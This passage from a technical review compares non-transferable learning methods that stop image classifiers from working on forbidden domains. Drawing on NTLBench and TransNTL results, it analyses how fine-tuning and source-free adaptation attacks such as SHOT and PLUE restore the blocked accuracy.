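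| TerraInc | 93.6 / 14.9 | 90.0 / 8.8 | 87.9 / 0.8 | 82.4 / 1.3 | 88.4 / 14.6 | 88.8 / 7.1 |
| Average | 83.0 / 43.0 | 76.3 / 14.8 | 76.9 / 12.2 | 69.6 / 10.4 | 79.0 / 15.3 | 74.4 / 18.1 |
| OA of the averages | 70.0 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 |

On digits, all five methods work. TA falls from 56.0% to 8.8–12.2%, close to chance for ten classes, and SA falls by at most 2.5 points. On CIFAR & STL, every method except SOPHON reduces TA to about 10% and lowers SA by 1.0 to 4.4 points.

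Hong and colleagues name CUTI-domain as the best method overall, but it leads H-NTL by only about half a point of OA. That gap is too small to show which method is better without repeated runs. H-NTL keeps more of the permitted ability on average, so an owner who cares most about paying customers might well prefer it.

H-NTL's TA of 42.7% on VLCS is harder to interpret because the five classes may not be equally common. If they were, guessing would score 20%, and 42.7% would suggest a weak barrier. But if 42.7% of the test images belonged to one class, a network that always predicted that class would get the same score, which is the problem Zeng and Lu noticed with texts. For VisDA, *COSMO* averages the accuracy of each class, so a network that always gives the same answer scores no better than chance. NTLBench would be easier to interpret if it also reported this average.

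On TerraInc, the reference model scores 93.6% on images from the source location and 14.9% on images from the target location. Ordinary training transfers so badly between camera sites that it leaves little target accuracy for a non-transferable method to remove. H-NTL lowers TA by 0.2 points and SA by 5.2 points, so the owner would have had about the same TA and a higher SA without it.

### Where the barriers cost too much

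The methods do much worse on Office-Home and DomainNet. On Office-Home, the original NTL method keeps nearly all of its SA but lowers TA by only 4.5 points. CUTI-domain, H-NTL and SOPHON lower TA by about 19 or 20 points, but they also lower SA by 9.7 to 20.4 points. CUPI-domain lowers TA to 2.3%, but its SA is only 11.6%, so the model is too inaccurate to be useful on either domain.

On DomainNet, CUPI-domain's SA is 0.8%, compared with 45.6% for the reference model. Its TA is 0.3%, about what guessing among 345 classes would score, so the low TA shows only that the network has failed to learn the task. No method has a higher OA on DomainNet than the reference model, which has no barrier. The reference model's OA is 67.9, and the best protected model, H-NTL, reaches 65.6.

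The number of classes is one likely reason. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) also found lower accuracy on Office-Home than on PACS, and suggested that this might be because Office-Home has 65 classes and PACS has seven. Office-Home also has few images per class. Training on 80% of the art domain gives the network about 30 images per class from which to learn both the permitted task and the barrier.

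The type of objective also seems to matter. On DomainNet, the three methods that raise the target error without a definite goal (the original NTL method, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain) keep between 0.8% and 14.0% SA. H-NTL and SOPHON, which give the network something specific to learn on target images, keep 33.3% and 30.1%. This fits the earlier warning that untargeted objectives may fail to converge. The pattern doesn't hold on Office-Home, where CUTI-domain keeps more SA than H-NTL or SOPHON at nearly the same TA.

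These two datasets also strongly affect the ranking. CUPI-domain comes fourth of the five methods by average OA, but over the other seven datasets it would come second, about half a point behind CUTI-domain, and its average SA loss would be 3.0 points instead of 13.4.

### One network for five methods

In these runs, where both methods use the same network, data and reference model, CUTI-domain lowers TA on digits by 2.7 points more than the original NTL method does. In CUTI-domain's own paper, the difference was 9.5 points. CUTI-domain also loses less SA here, 0.8 points compared with 2.1.

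The shared setup can also make a method look worse than it is. With real target data, the original NTL method lowered TA on Office-Home by 41.7 points in *Say No to Freeloader* but by 4.5 in NTLBench. CUPI-domain lost 54.7 points of SA on Office-Home and 44.9 on DomainNet in NTLBench, about ten times as much as its source-only version lost in *Say No to Freeloader*. It had real target data in NTLBench, which should have made the problem easier. CUPI-domain probably fails with NTLBench's network, image size or choice of settings, since the different pairs of domains can hardly explain gaps this large.

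CUPI-domain's OA on DomainNet is 50.3. A network that gives the same answer to every image also has an OA of about 50, because its SA and TA are nearly equal when the classes are evenly spread. If Hong and colleagues searched for settings separately on each dataset, none of the five values they tried can have produced a working model, and they needed a wider search before concluding anything about the method. If they chose the values once for all the datasets, CUPI-domain may have had the wrong settings for DomainNet.

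The argument that NTLBench treated a method unfairly is strongest for SOPHON. SOPHON is meant to protect a finished model, and Deng and colleagues developed it mainly on CAFormer, a more modern network than VGG. Their default learning rates suit that setup, and NTLBench takes learning rates from each method's original code. They used graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Hong and colleagues used RTX 4090 cards with 24 gigabytes. Hong and colleagues don't state how many rounds or simulated steps SOPHON received within its 50 epochs. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that defences such as SOPHON need "an extremely high number of training epochs".

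The choice of VGG is probably not the main reason SOPHON did poorly in NTLBench. VGG did worst of the five classifier architectures in Deng and colleagues' tests of SOPHON, but a protected VGG model still scored only 18.0% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, and no architecture lost more than 4.2 points of SA. In NTLBench, SOPHON lost 18.7 points of SA on CIFAR & STL before any attack.

A more important difference may be that the two domains in NTLBench share their classes. In Deng and colleagues' main test, the classes differed and the unprotected model already failed on the target, so SOPHON only had to keep accuracy there from rising. In NTLBench, it has to make a model that recognises ships in CIFAR-10 fail on ships in STL-10, where the reference model's TA is 65.7%. SOPHON's TA is furthest from that of the other methods on CIFAR & STL and RotatedMNIST, the two datasets where the reference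 model transfers best.

SOPHON also seems to have had too little training on the source task. When Hong and colleagues later fine-tuned its CIFAR & STL model on a tenth of the source data, SA rose from 69.5% to 83.4%, while the same fine-tuning changed the other four methods' SA by less than one percentage point. The attack results for SOPHON therefore come from a poorly trained model and are weak evidence of how well SOPHON would resist attack with the training its designers gave it.

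## Attacks that use permitted data

Any permitted user who has a barrier model's weights can fine-tune the model on source data, without any forbidden images. In early tests, such fine-tuning seemed to leave the barrier intact, but a later attack designed to remove barriers this way succeeded on most of those it was tried on.

### Early tests with watermark removal

A watermark in a model is a hidden behaviour that identifies its owner, and researchers have developed several ways to erase one. In the ownership-verification setting, where the model must fail on images that carry the owner's pattern, Wang and colleagues tried six of these ways on the original NTL method:

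- **FTAL** fine-tunes all the weights.
- **RTAL** replaces the classifier on top of the network with a random one, then trains everything.
- **EWC** fine-tunes with a learning rate that depends on how important each weight is.
- **AU** adds unlabelled images from similar domains and uses the model's own predictions as their labels.
- **Overwriting** trains a second watermark into the model.
- **Pruning** deletes 70% of the weights.

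The first four attacks used 30% of the training data and ran for 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the barrier model scored 14.8% on patterned images before the six attacks and between 12.9% and 15.0% after them. Across eight source datasets, no attack raised accuracy on patterned images by more than 3.0 points. Pruning mainly harmed the permitted task, lowering accuracy on clean SVHN images from 89.0% to 56.7%.

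Wang and colleagues concluded that their ownership check was "robust to state-of-the-art watermark removal methods". They argued that a model memorises an ordinary watermark and forgets it with further training, whereas NTL's mistakes depend on target-domain features that have little to do with the source task. According to Hong and colleagues, early tests of CUTI-domain with up to 30% of the source data also suggested robustness.

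The evidence was narrower than the conclusion because none of the six attacks was designed to break an NTL barrier. AU may even have strengthened the barrier, because a barrier model tends to put unfamiliar images into one wrong class, so its predictions would have been poor labels for images from other domains.

### Four basic ways to fine-tune

NTLBench's four basic strategies have the following names:

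| | Keep the final layer | Reset the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Train all the weights | direct-all | initFC-all |
| Train only the final layer | direct-FC | initFC-FC |

"FC" stands for "fully connected", the type of layer that usually comes last in a classifier. FTAL is the same as direct-all, and RTAL is close to initFC-all.

These strategies do little to weaken the barrier when the attacker has only source data. A barrier model already classifies most source images well, and such images barely change its weights. Resetting the final layer causes larger errors at first, and therefore larger updates, but training on source images still does not teach the network to treat target images differently. Training only the final layer leaves the features unchanged.

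A barrier can survive ordinary fine-tuning on source data because the training never affects it. To find out whether the barrier is hard to remove, a tester needs source data that trigger the same failure as the target domain.

### Failure on noisy source images

Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, found such data by adding random noise to source images. They trained models with MNIST as the source and MNIST-M as the target, then tested them on altered MNIST digits and on SVHN, which they had not used in training. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

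| Test images | Supervised reference | Original NTL method | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test images | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| MNIST with noise of 0.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| MNIST with noise of 0.5 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 9.1 |
| MNIST with noise of 1.0 | 72.1 | 29.9 | 9.1 |
| MNIST with five strong distortions | 90.1 | 71.1 | 39.1 |
| SVHN | 37.9 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| MNIST-M (the target) | 69.2 | 17.2 | 9.9 |

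The noise levels are standard deviations. A target-specified barrier should block only MNIST-M, but both barrier models also failed on noisy digits that the reference model could still classify.

The barrier models failed at much lower noise levels on photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target, noise of 0.05 left the reference model's accuracy at 100.0% but reduced the original NTL method to 56.0% and CUTI-domain to 65.8%. At 0.1, the reference model still scored 97.4%, while the other two scored about 10%, no better than guessing. The reference model's 100.0% is well above its 86.6% on ordinary test images, so the noisy images probably came from the training set. The barrier models would then have failed on slightly altered copies of their own training images.

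This also matters to honest users. Researchers usually measure SA on clean images, so a model with a high SA can still fail when a permitted photograph is a little grainy.

Hong, Shen and Liu found that the models give almost all noisy source images the same label that they give to the target domain. For example, a model that labels every STL-10 picture a frog will also tend to label a noisy CIFAR-10 ship a frog. The supervised reference model makes more varied predictions on both noisy source images and target images.

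The other pattern is extreme confidence, measured by the largest raw score the network gives any class. As noise increases, an ordinary model's largest score falls, but a barrier model's rises. In the charts for CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.1, the score axis runs to about 100 for the reference model, 1,000 for the original NTL method and 10,000 for CUTI-domain. In a ten-class task, a lead of 10 over every other class is enough for a probability of 99.96%.

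The scores are probably high because these two methods train by raising the error on target images, an objective that keeps pushing the scores apart even after the network has got an image wrong. But the weakness doesn't seem to depend on high scores. When Hong, Shen and Liu trained CUTI-domain on networks with batch normalisation, the scores were much lower, but noisy images still fell into the target's class and the attack still worked.

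### Sharp and flat minima

To explain why the failure spreads so far, Hong, Shen and Liu plotted how the loss changes when the weights move slightly from their trained values. A small change raises the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but only a little at a flat one. Earlier research had linked flat minima to better performance on unfamiliar data.

The barrier models were at very sharp minima on the source domain and relatively flat minima on the target domain. Hong, Shen and Liu conclude that the models' failure on the target domain generalises better than their ability to classify source images. The models therefore process an image from neither domain, such as a noisy source image, as they would a target image.

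This account fits the results, but the plots don't prove that sharpness is the cause. Sharpness may partly be another effect of the high scores. If every raw score in a network were ten times as large, its predictions would be the same, but each mistake would add roughly ten times as much to the loss. A small change in the weights that causes a few mistakes would then appear as a steep rise in the loss.

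### Using the model as its own teacher

Hong, Shen and Liu built the TransNTL attack on this diagnosis. The attacker lacks target images, so TransNTL uses altered source images instead. These trigger the same failure, and the attacker knows the right answers for them because the model still classifies the original images correctly.

The attack adds a repair term to ordinary fine-tuning on source data:

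$$L_{\text{repair}}=\max_{p\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_c}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(p(x)),\,f_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $D_c$ is the attacker's small set of source images, $P$ is a set of alterations such as noise and blur, and $p(x)$ is an altered copy of image $x$. The KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions for the copy differ from those for the original. The maximum selects the alteration that causes the largest difference, and training then reduces that difference.

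Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to "ship" for a clean picture of a ship, but a probability near 100% to "frog" for a noisy copy. The repair term is then large, and training changes the weights until the model also classifies the noisy copy as a ship. If the same weights were making the model misclassify STL-10 ships as frogs, this training corrects those errors too. The attack also searches for weights around which the loss is flat, to counter the sharp minimum on the source domain.

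Hong, Shen and Liu measured how much each part of the attack contributes. With CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target, ordinary fine-tuning left CUTI-domain's TA at 9.9%. Adding the repair term raised it to 59.3%, and adding the search for flatness raised it to 62.3%. For the original NTL method, the three figures were 10.1%, 44.8% and 49.7%. On VisDA, flatness again added only 3 to 6 points. The repair term therefore accounts for most of the gain in TA, which suggests that the shared failure on noisy and target images matters more than the sharp minimum.

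### How much accuracy comes back

In the main experiments, the attacker had 10% of the source data. This was about 800 images, since Hong, Shen and Liu followed the earlier papers' split of 8,000 training images. The table shows TA in per cent before and after TransNTL.

| Source and target | Supervised reference | Original NTL method | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, other digits | 47.5 | 12.2 → 37.6 | 8.7 → 48.4 |
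| SVHN, other digits | 54.7 | 10.6 → 48.2 | 10.9 → 55.3 |
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 68.5 | 10.1 → 49.7 | 9.9 → 62.3 |
| STL-10, CIFAR-10 | 62.4 | 11.1 → 60.3 | 10.2 → 65.2 |
| VisDA synthetic, VisDA real | 34.0 | 5.5 → 22.5 | 10.3 → 31.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with pattern | 61.5 | 9.5 → 38.3 | 10.5 → 54.0 |
| VisDA synthetic, the same with pattern | 94.0 | 16.3 → 85.3 | 17.6 → 89.3 |

The attack lowered SA by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The gain of about 72 points cited in the abstract comes from the last row, where CUTI-domain's TA rose by 71.7. The target in that row is the source images with an added pattern. An ordinary model scores 94.0% on these images, so the attack had a lot of accuracy to restore. When the target was a separate dataset, the largest gain was 55.0 points, with STL-10 as the source and CIFAR-10 as the target.

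In three cases, the attacked CUTI-domain model had a higher TA than the supervised reference model. Training on noisy and blurred images can help any classifier handle unfamiliar data, so the reference model's TA isn't an upper limit on what the attack can reach. A fairer comparison would give the reference model the same extra training.

Ownership verification depends on the gap between a model's scores on clean and patterned images. On VisDA, the attacked CUTI-domain model scored 90.3% on clean images and 89.3% on patterned ones, which left the owner without evidence. On CIFAR-10, the attacked original NTL model still had a gap of 39 points, compared with 25 for a model with no barrier. An owner might still notice the difference, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute.

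TransNTL also weakened authorisation, where the model should work only on images that carry the owner's pattern. On VisDA, the original NTL method's accuracy on unauthorised data rose from 17.1% to 45.8%, compared with 55.1% for the supervised reference. Its accuracy on authorised data fell from 93.9% to 88.4%.

Hong, Shen and Liu also ran six existing attacks with the same 10% of the data. Most failed on natural target domains, but several succeeded on patterned VisDA images. There, RTAL raised the accuracy of the original NTL method from 16.3% to 33.4%. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that looks for flat minima, raised it to 58.9% and raised the accuracy of CUTI-domain to 83.2%. Wang and colleagues had reported only 15.7% after RTAL with three times as much data, although the two studies may have used different networks. Existing attacks were therefore enough to show that the early conclusion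 was unreliable for this dataset.

TransNTL also worked with only 1% of the source images, about eight per class. It raised CUTI-domain's TA on STL-10 to 57.2%, while SA fell from 84.3% to 76.0%. The experiments don't include the obvious alternative for an attacker, training a free ImageNet model on the same images. But eight images per class would probably be too few to produce such a good classifier that way, so most of the recovered ability must have been in the barrier model already, as the keys in UNTL also suggested.

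### Source-data attacks in NTLBench

NTLBench extended the test to three more methods, using the CIFAR & STL setup described earlier and 10% of the training set. The table shows SA followed by TA, as Hong and colleagues report them.

| Method | No attack | direct-FC | initFC-FC | direct-all | initFC-all | TransNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL method | 83.9 / 9.9 | 84.0 / 9.9 | 84.2 / 10.0 | 84.7 / 9.8 | 84.0 / 9.8 | 81.7 / 44.3 |
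| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.6 | 85.2 / 10.6 | 85.4 / 10.6 | 85.3 / 10.9 | 84.2 / 10.6 | 81.3 / 61.0 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 87.3 / 9.9 | 87.2 / 10.2 | 88.0 / 10.1 | 87.8 / 16.2 | 86.3 / 63.7 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 74.3 / 23.8 | 71.9 / 23.3 | 83.4 / 32.2 | 82.2 / 38.1 | 83.8 / 60.1 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 86.1 / 11.3 | 85.9 / 11.3 | 85.5 / 11.3 | 85.3 / 11.4 | 83.1 / 60.6 |

Basic fine-tuning raised TA by at most 0.3 points for the original NTL method, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain. Judged by these four attacks alone, all three methods would seem robust. H-NTL's TA rose by 6.3 points when the attacker reset the final layer and trained the whole network. SOPHON's TA rose by as much as 13.3 points, but its model was poorly trained on the source task to begin with, so some of the increase probably came from finishing that training.

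TransNTL raised TA to between 44.3% and 63.7%, compared with 65.7% for the supervised reference model. It restored 96% of the accuracy that the barrier had removed for H-NTL, 91% for both CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, 86% for SOPHON and 62% for the original NTL method. SA fell by no more than 3.8 points. For SOPHON it rose by 14.3 points, so the attacker got a model that was better on both domains.

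H-NTL and SOPHON train the network towards definite goals on target images, which makes training more stable but didn't protect either model from attacks that use source data. SOPHON's simulated attacks all use target images, so its training doesn't prepare the model for an attacker who has only source data.

The original NTL method resisted these attacks best. In Hong, Shen and Liu's experiments, it also regained less accuracy than CUTI-domain in all five tests on separate datasets and in both ownership-verification tests, though the two methods' gains were about equal in the VisDA authorisation test. It is the only one of the five methods that both changes the outputs and separates the features of the two domains. Separating the features may make the damage harder to repair, as Wang and colleagues intended, but the methods also differ in other ways. Testing this would require running the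 original method with and without its feature term under the same attack.

Hong and Liu worked on both TransNTL and NTLBench, so these results are not an independent replication. However, the results are also unfavourable to H-NTL, which both helped develop and which lost almost all of its barrier. Attackers may not need the weights, since *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) attacks a barrier by altering the input images.

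### Repairing the weakness before release

The defence that Hong, Shen and Liu propose applies the attack's repair term while the owner is still training the barrier:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=L_{\text{ntl}}+\lambda_{\text{df}}\,\max_{p\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(p(x)),\,f_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda_{\text{df}}$ sets how much the new term counts. The model learns to fail on target images while treating altered source images like the originals. Noisy source images then no longer trigger this failure, so an attacker who fine-tunes on them has no errors to correct. The model should also work on permitted users' slightly noisy or blurred photographs.

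Hong, Shen and Liu added the term to CUTI-domain and called the result R-CUTI. With CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target, TransNTL raised the TA of plain CUTI-domain from 9.9% to 62.3% but left R-CUTI's at 10.0%. R-CUTI's SA was only slightly lower, at 83.6% compared with 84.3% for the plain version.

The result on VisDA was much weaker. TransNTL raised R-CUTI's TA by 16.6 points, from 7.0% to 23.6%, compared with a rise of 20.9 points for plain CUTI-domain. A model with no barrier scores 34.0% on this target, so the attack restored about three fifths of the accuracy R-CUTI had removed. Hong, Shen and Liu correctly describe R-CUTI as more robust in both cases, but its barrier withstood the attack only in the first.

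They report testing R-CUTI only against the standard TransNTL attack, not against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. This is a serious gap because the defence covers a chosen set of alterations, and an informed attacker could look for other changes to source images that still trigger the target failure. R-CUTI still assigns the target domain to a single class with high confidence, so the behaviour that TransNTL exploits remains in the model, though further from the source images. NTLBench does not include R-CUTI, so its results don't show whether the defence works on other datasets or against other attacks.

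The defence also conflicts with source-only NTL, which trains the model to fail on altered source images, such as H-NTL's blurred and sharpened copies, while the repair term trains it to succeed on similar images. An owner could try to combine the two by repairing mild alterations and forbidding strong ones, but would have to decide how different an image must be before the model should reject it. Hong, Shen and Liu tested the defence only with known target domains, where this problem doesn't arise.

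## Attacks that use forbidden data

An attacker who has the model's weights and some forbidden images can train the model on the task its owner tried to block. If the images are labeled, the attacker can use ordinary supervised training. If not, the attacker has to get labels from another source, usually the model itself.

NTLBench tests both situations on the same CIFAR & STL models it uses for source-data attacks, again with 10% of the training set. With STL-10 as the target, that would be about 1,040 images, or roughly 100 per class.

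### Fine-tuning with labels

Hong and colleagues used the same four basic strategies as in their source-data tests. Each strategy either keeps or resets the final layer, and trains either all the weights or only that layer. The table shows SA followed by TA, in per cent.

| Method | No attack | direct-FC | initFC-FC | direct-all | initFC-all | Highest TA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL method | 83.9 / 9.9 | 64.2 / 10.2 | 33.9 / 9.6 | 13.9 / 17.6 | 23.9 / 37.8 | 37.8 |
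| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 38.0 / 10.6 | 30.2 / 9.7 | 10.1 / 8.8 | 13.3 / 15.9 | 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 87.1 / 10.0 | 19.1 / 9.7 | 84.7 / 53.3 | 19.0 / 10.4 | 53.3 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 70.5 / 24.5 | 21.6 / 16.8 | 68.0 / 72.9 | 59.0 / 68.5 | 72.9 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 78.6 / 11.0 | 21.8 / 12.1 | 51.9 / 58.4 | 41.2 / 53.1 | 58.4 |

Training only a new final layer never raised TA by more than 0.8 points, even for CUTI-domain, H-NTL and CUPI-domain, which act only on outputs. Wang and colleagues feared that acting only on outputs would make a barrier easy to repair, but training with these methods seems to have changed the features too. But the test is weak, because VGG networks usually have other fully connected layers just below the last, and this attack leaves those frozen. When Deng and colleagues trained a new final layer on a model protected with the original NTL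 method, using a different network and different classes, TA reached 56.2%.

Training all the weights raised TA above 50% for H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain. For H-NTL, TA was 53.3% when the attacker kept the final layer, but 10.4% when the attacker reset it. An owner who had tested only the reset would have concluded that H-NTL withstands fine-tuning.

These attacks were worthwhile only if they beat what the attacker could have achieved without the protected model. NTLBench doesn't report results for a network trained from scratch on the attacker's images or for a supervised reference model fine-tuned on them. As a rough guide, Deng and colleagues reached 46.3% on STL-10 by training from scratch on at least 2,500 labelled images. An attacker with 1,040 would probably do worse, although the network was different. By that standard, H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain gave the attacker a real advantage,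 but the other two methods probably didn't, at least under these four strategies.

### When fine-tuning wrecks the model

Several attacks left models useless on both domains. After direct-all, CUTI-domain scored 10.1% on the source and 8.8% on the target, about the same as guessing. The original NTL method ended at 13.9% and 17.6%, and H-NTL ended at 19.0% and 10.4% after initFC-all.

A wrecked model does not show that the barrier held. The attacker still has the original weights and can start again with other settings.

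The very high raw scores that Hong, Shen and Liu found in barrier models may explain some of these failures. When a network misclassifies an image, the slope of the loss with respect to a raw score is never larger than 1, but the slope with respect to a weight also depends on the feature that the weight multiplies. If that feature is 2, a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weight by at most 0.02 per step. If it is 500, the same learning rate can change the weight by 5, enough to ruin the network in a few steps. VGG-13 without batch normalisation has no layer that brings such values back to a normal range. In the earlier experiments, the two methods that direct-all damaged most, the original NTL method and CUTI-domain, had raw scores in the hundreds or thousands.

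A poorly chosen learning rate can hurt fine-tuning even without a barrier. Deng and colleagues found that 0.01 was too high for fine-tuning their unprotected model, while 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. Hong and colleagues don't say whether they tuned the attack's learning rate for each method, and a single rate could easily work well on a model protected by H-NTL but badly damage one protected by CUTI-domain.

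The attacks without labels, described below, provide stronger evidence of bad tuning. One raised CUTI-domain's TA to 63.8% and the original NTL method's to 52.8%. An attacker with labelled images can ignore the labels and run that attack, so the 15.9% and 37.8% in the table greatly understate what such an attacker can do.

### Why SOPHON did worst

SOPHON is the only one of the five methods that trains against simulated fine-tuning, yet it ended with the highest TA, 72.9%. That is 7.2 points above the supervised reference model, which had seen no target labels. Deng and colleagues, who introduced SOPHON, measured 15.2% after 20 epochs of the same attack strategy.

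The 50 epochs that NTLBench allowed the attacker probably don't explain the gap, because the attacker had so few images. In batches of 200, the size that Deng and colleagues used, 50 epochs would be about 300 training steps on 1,040 images and 1,200 on 4,800 CIFAR-10 images. Deng and colleagues ran 5,000 steps in their main test, and with batches of 50, the model was still stuck after 20,000. Unless NTLBench used very small batches, SOPHON failed there against a shorter attack than one it had already withstood.

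The optimiser may also differ. Hong and colleagues don't name the one they used in the attack, and SOPHON held up much better against Momentum than against Adam. But even with Adam, accuracy in Deng and colleagues' experiment was still 10.0% after 2,500 steps.

More likely, the SOPHON model in NTLBench had little resistance to begin with. It was undertrained on the source task, and the classes that CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share make it harder for SOPHON to prevent fine-tuning on the target domain. For example, training steps that improve recognition of ships in the source domain also tend to improve it in the target domain, while the updates based on simulated attacks have the opposite effect. The real attack trained the network on ships of the target domain and lowered SA by only 1.6 points, which suggests that both tasks rely on largely the same features.

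One way to check would be to run Deng and colleagues' own 20-epoch attack on the NTLBench model. If TA rose quickly, the training had failed to reproduce SOPHON's protection, and the 72.9% would be weak evidence about SOPHON as its designers trained it. The result would still matter to owners, who may also fail to reproduce the protection when they apply the method to a new network and dataset.

### Learning from images without labels

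Source-free domain adaptation began as a way to share models when their training data must stay private. For example, a hospital might share a trained classifier but not its patients' scans. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, also point out that models are easier to send than data. The source images of one standard collection take up 7,885 megabytes, while a model trained on them takes up 173.

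These methods use properties that a good classifier should have on any collection of images. It should be fairly certain about each image, give varied answers across the collection, and tend to give images with similar features the same label. Most of the methods then treat some of the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as correct labels. Much of the research concerns how to reduce errors in these pseudo-labels.

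### How SHOT works

SHOT, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed, freezes the classifier at the top of the network and retrains the feature extractor below it. The aim is to make target images produce the kind of features that the classifier already understands. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)\;+\;\sum_k \bar p_k\log \bar p_k\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\log p_{\hat y}(x)$$

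where $p_k(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for target image $x$, $\bar p_k$ is the average of that probability over all target images, $\hat y$ is the image's pseudo-label, and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term falls to zero when the model is certain about every image. The second is lowest when the model uses all classes equally often. Without it, the network could minimise the first term by giving every image the same label.

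Barrier models often assign the whole target domain to one class with near certainty. The second term should then push the predictions apart, but if every image receives exactly the same prediction, the slopes of the first two terms cancel and the network doesn't change. If the predictions differ slightly, the terms can amplify the differences, but only slowly, because the slopes are proportional to the tiny probabilities of the other classes.

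The pseudo-labels have to do most of the work in such a model. Liang and colleagues introduced them for a different reason. Suppose an image belongs to the second of five classes and the model predicts 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first term would push this towards certainty about the wrong class. SHOT therefore computes an average feature vector, or centroid, for each class:

$$c_k=\frac{\sum_x p_k(x)\,g(x)}{\sum_x p_k(x)}$$

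where $g(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$. Each image takes the label of the centroid closest to it in angle. SHOT then recomputes the centroids from these labels and assigns the labels once more.

Dividing by the sum means that only relative probabilities matter. Suppose a barrier model classifies two images as frogs, but gives "ship" a probability of one in a million for the first and one in a billion for the second. The first image then counts a thousand times as much towards the ship centroid. Differences too small to change the model's predictions can thus produce varied pseudo-labels, which create large errors for training to correct. But if the raw scores are more than about 100 apart, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the smaller probabilities to zero and these differences are lost.

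SHOT was also designed for models that are easier to adapt. Liang and colleagues train the source model with smoothed labels, which in a ten-class task give the correct class a target of 0.91 instead of 1. This discourages extreme confidence and helps the features form tight, evenly separated clusters. An attacker has to use the model as the owner trained it, possibly without smoothed labels.

### How PLUE works

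SHOT gives every pseudo-label equal weight, including the wrong ones. *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a survey of these methods, describes several that filter out uncertain pseudo-labels or reduce their influence. One measures uncertainty by how much a prediction varies when random parts of the network are switched off.

Litrico, Del Bue and Morerio (2023), in *Guiding Pseudo-labels with Uncertainty Estimation for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, judge a pseudo-label by the images around it. Their method, PLUE, finds the target images with the most similar features and averages the model's predictions for them. The most probable class in this average, $\hat p$, becomes the new pseudo-label. Its weight in training is

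$$w=\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_c \hat p_c\log \hat p_c}{\log C}\right)$$

for $C$ classes. The weight is 1 when all the neighbours are certain of the same class, and 0.37 when the average is spread evenly over all the classes. In a three-class task, an average of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 gives about 0.56. Even the least certain label therefore keeps more than a third of the influence of a certain one.

Neighbours are useful only if similar features indicate the same class. PLUE encourages this with contrastive learning, which needs no labels. It makes two altered versions of each image, such as by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give them similar features while pushing the features of other images away. It doesn't push two images apart if they shared a pseudo-label in any of the last few epochs, because they may belong to the same class.

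Both safeguards could fail with a barrier model. If the model predicts "frog" with complete certainty for all of an image's neighbours, PLUE gives the wrong label its full weight. If every image has the same pseudo-label, no pairs are left to push apart.

### The other four methods

NRC also relies on neighbours. It trains the model to make similar predictions for similar images, with more weight on pairs in which each image is among the other's nearest neighbours. CoWA gives each pseudo-label a confidence score based on both the model's prediction and how the target features cluster.

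AdaContrast, on which PLUE builds, combines averages over neighbours with contrastive learning. But it gives all pseudo-labels equal weight and compares only the current labels when deciding which images to push apart. DIFO adds a second model, a multimodal network trained on images and text. It adapts this model to the target images by adjusting its text prompts, then trains the attacked network to agree with the adapted model.

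### Results without labels

The table again shows SA followed by TA for the CIFAR & STL models.

| Method | No attack | SHOT | CoWA | NRC | PLUE | AdaContrast | DIFO | Highest TA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL method | 83.9 / 9.9 | 63.0 / 29.6 | 81.1 / 12.4 | 57.7 / 19.8 | 71.5 / 52.8 | 9.4 / 9.8 | 9.2 / 9.2 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 35.3 / 34.7 | 84.0 / 12.7 | 39.4 / 35.5 | 76.1 / 63.8 | 9.3 / 10.0 | 9.2 / 9.2 | 63.8 |
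| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 86.6 / 41.9 | 87.2 / 10.1 | 87.3 / 12.1 | 85.5 / 20.1 | 86.3 / 12.1 | 85.0 / 42.1 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 64.8 / 56.7 | 69.2 / 26.1 | 66.6 / 55.6 | 75.5 / 41.1 | 64.5 / 33.4 | 56.3 / 51.3 | 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 85.5 / 11.3 | 85.8 / 11.3 | 85.7 / 11.3 | 86.0 / 12.2 | 82.4 / 43.6 | 47.2 / 11.3 | 48.4 / 10.4 | 43.6 |

Every method's TA rose by more than 30 points under at least one attack. PLUE raised CUTI-domain's TA to within two points of the supervised reference model's 65.7%, while SA remained at 76.1%. Wang and colleagues expected early on that such attacks would fail, and CoWA did, raising TA by at most 2.5 points.

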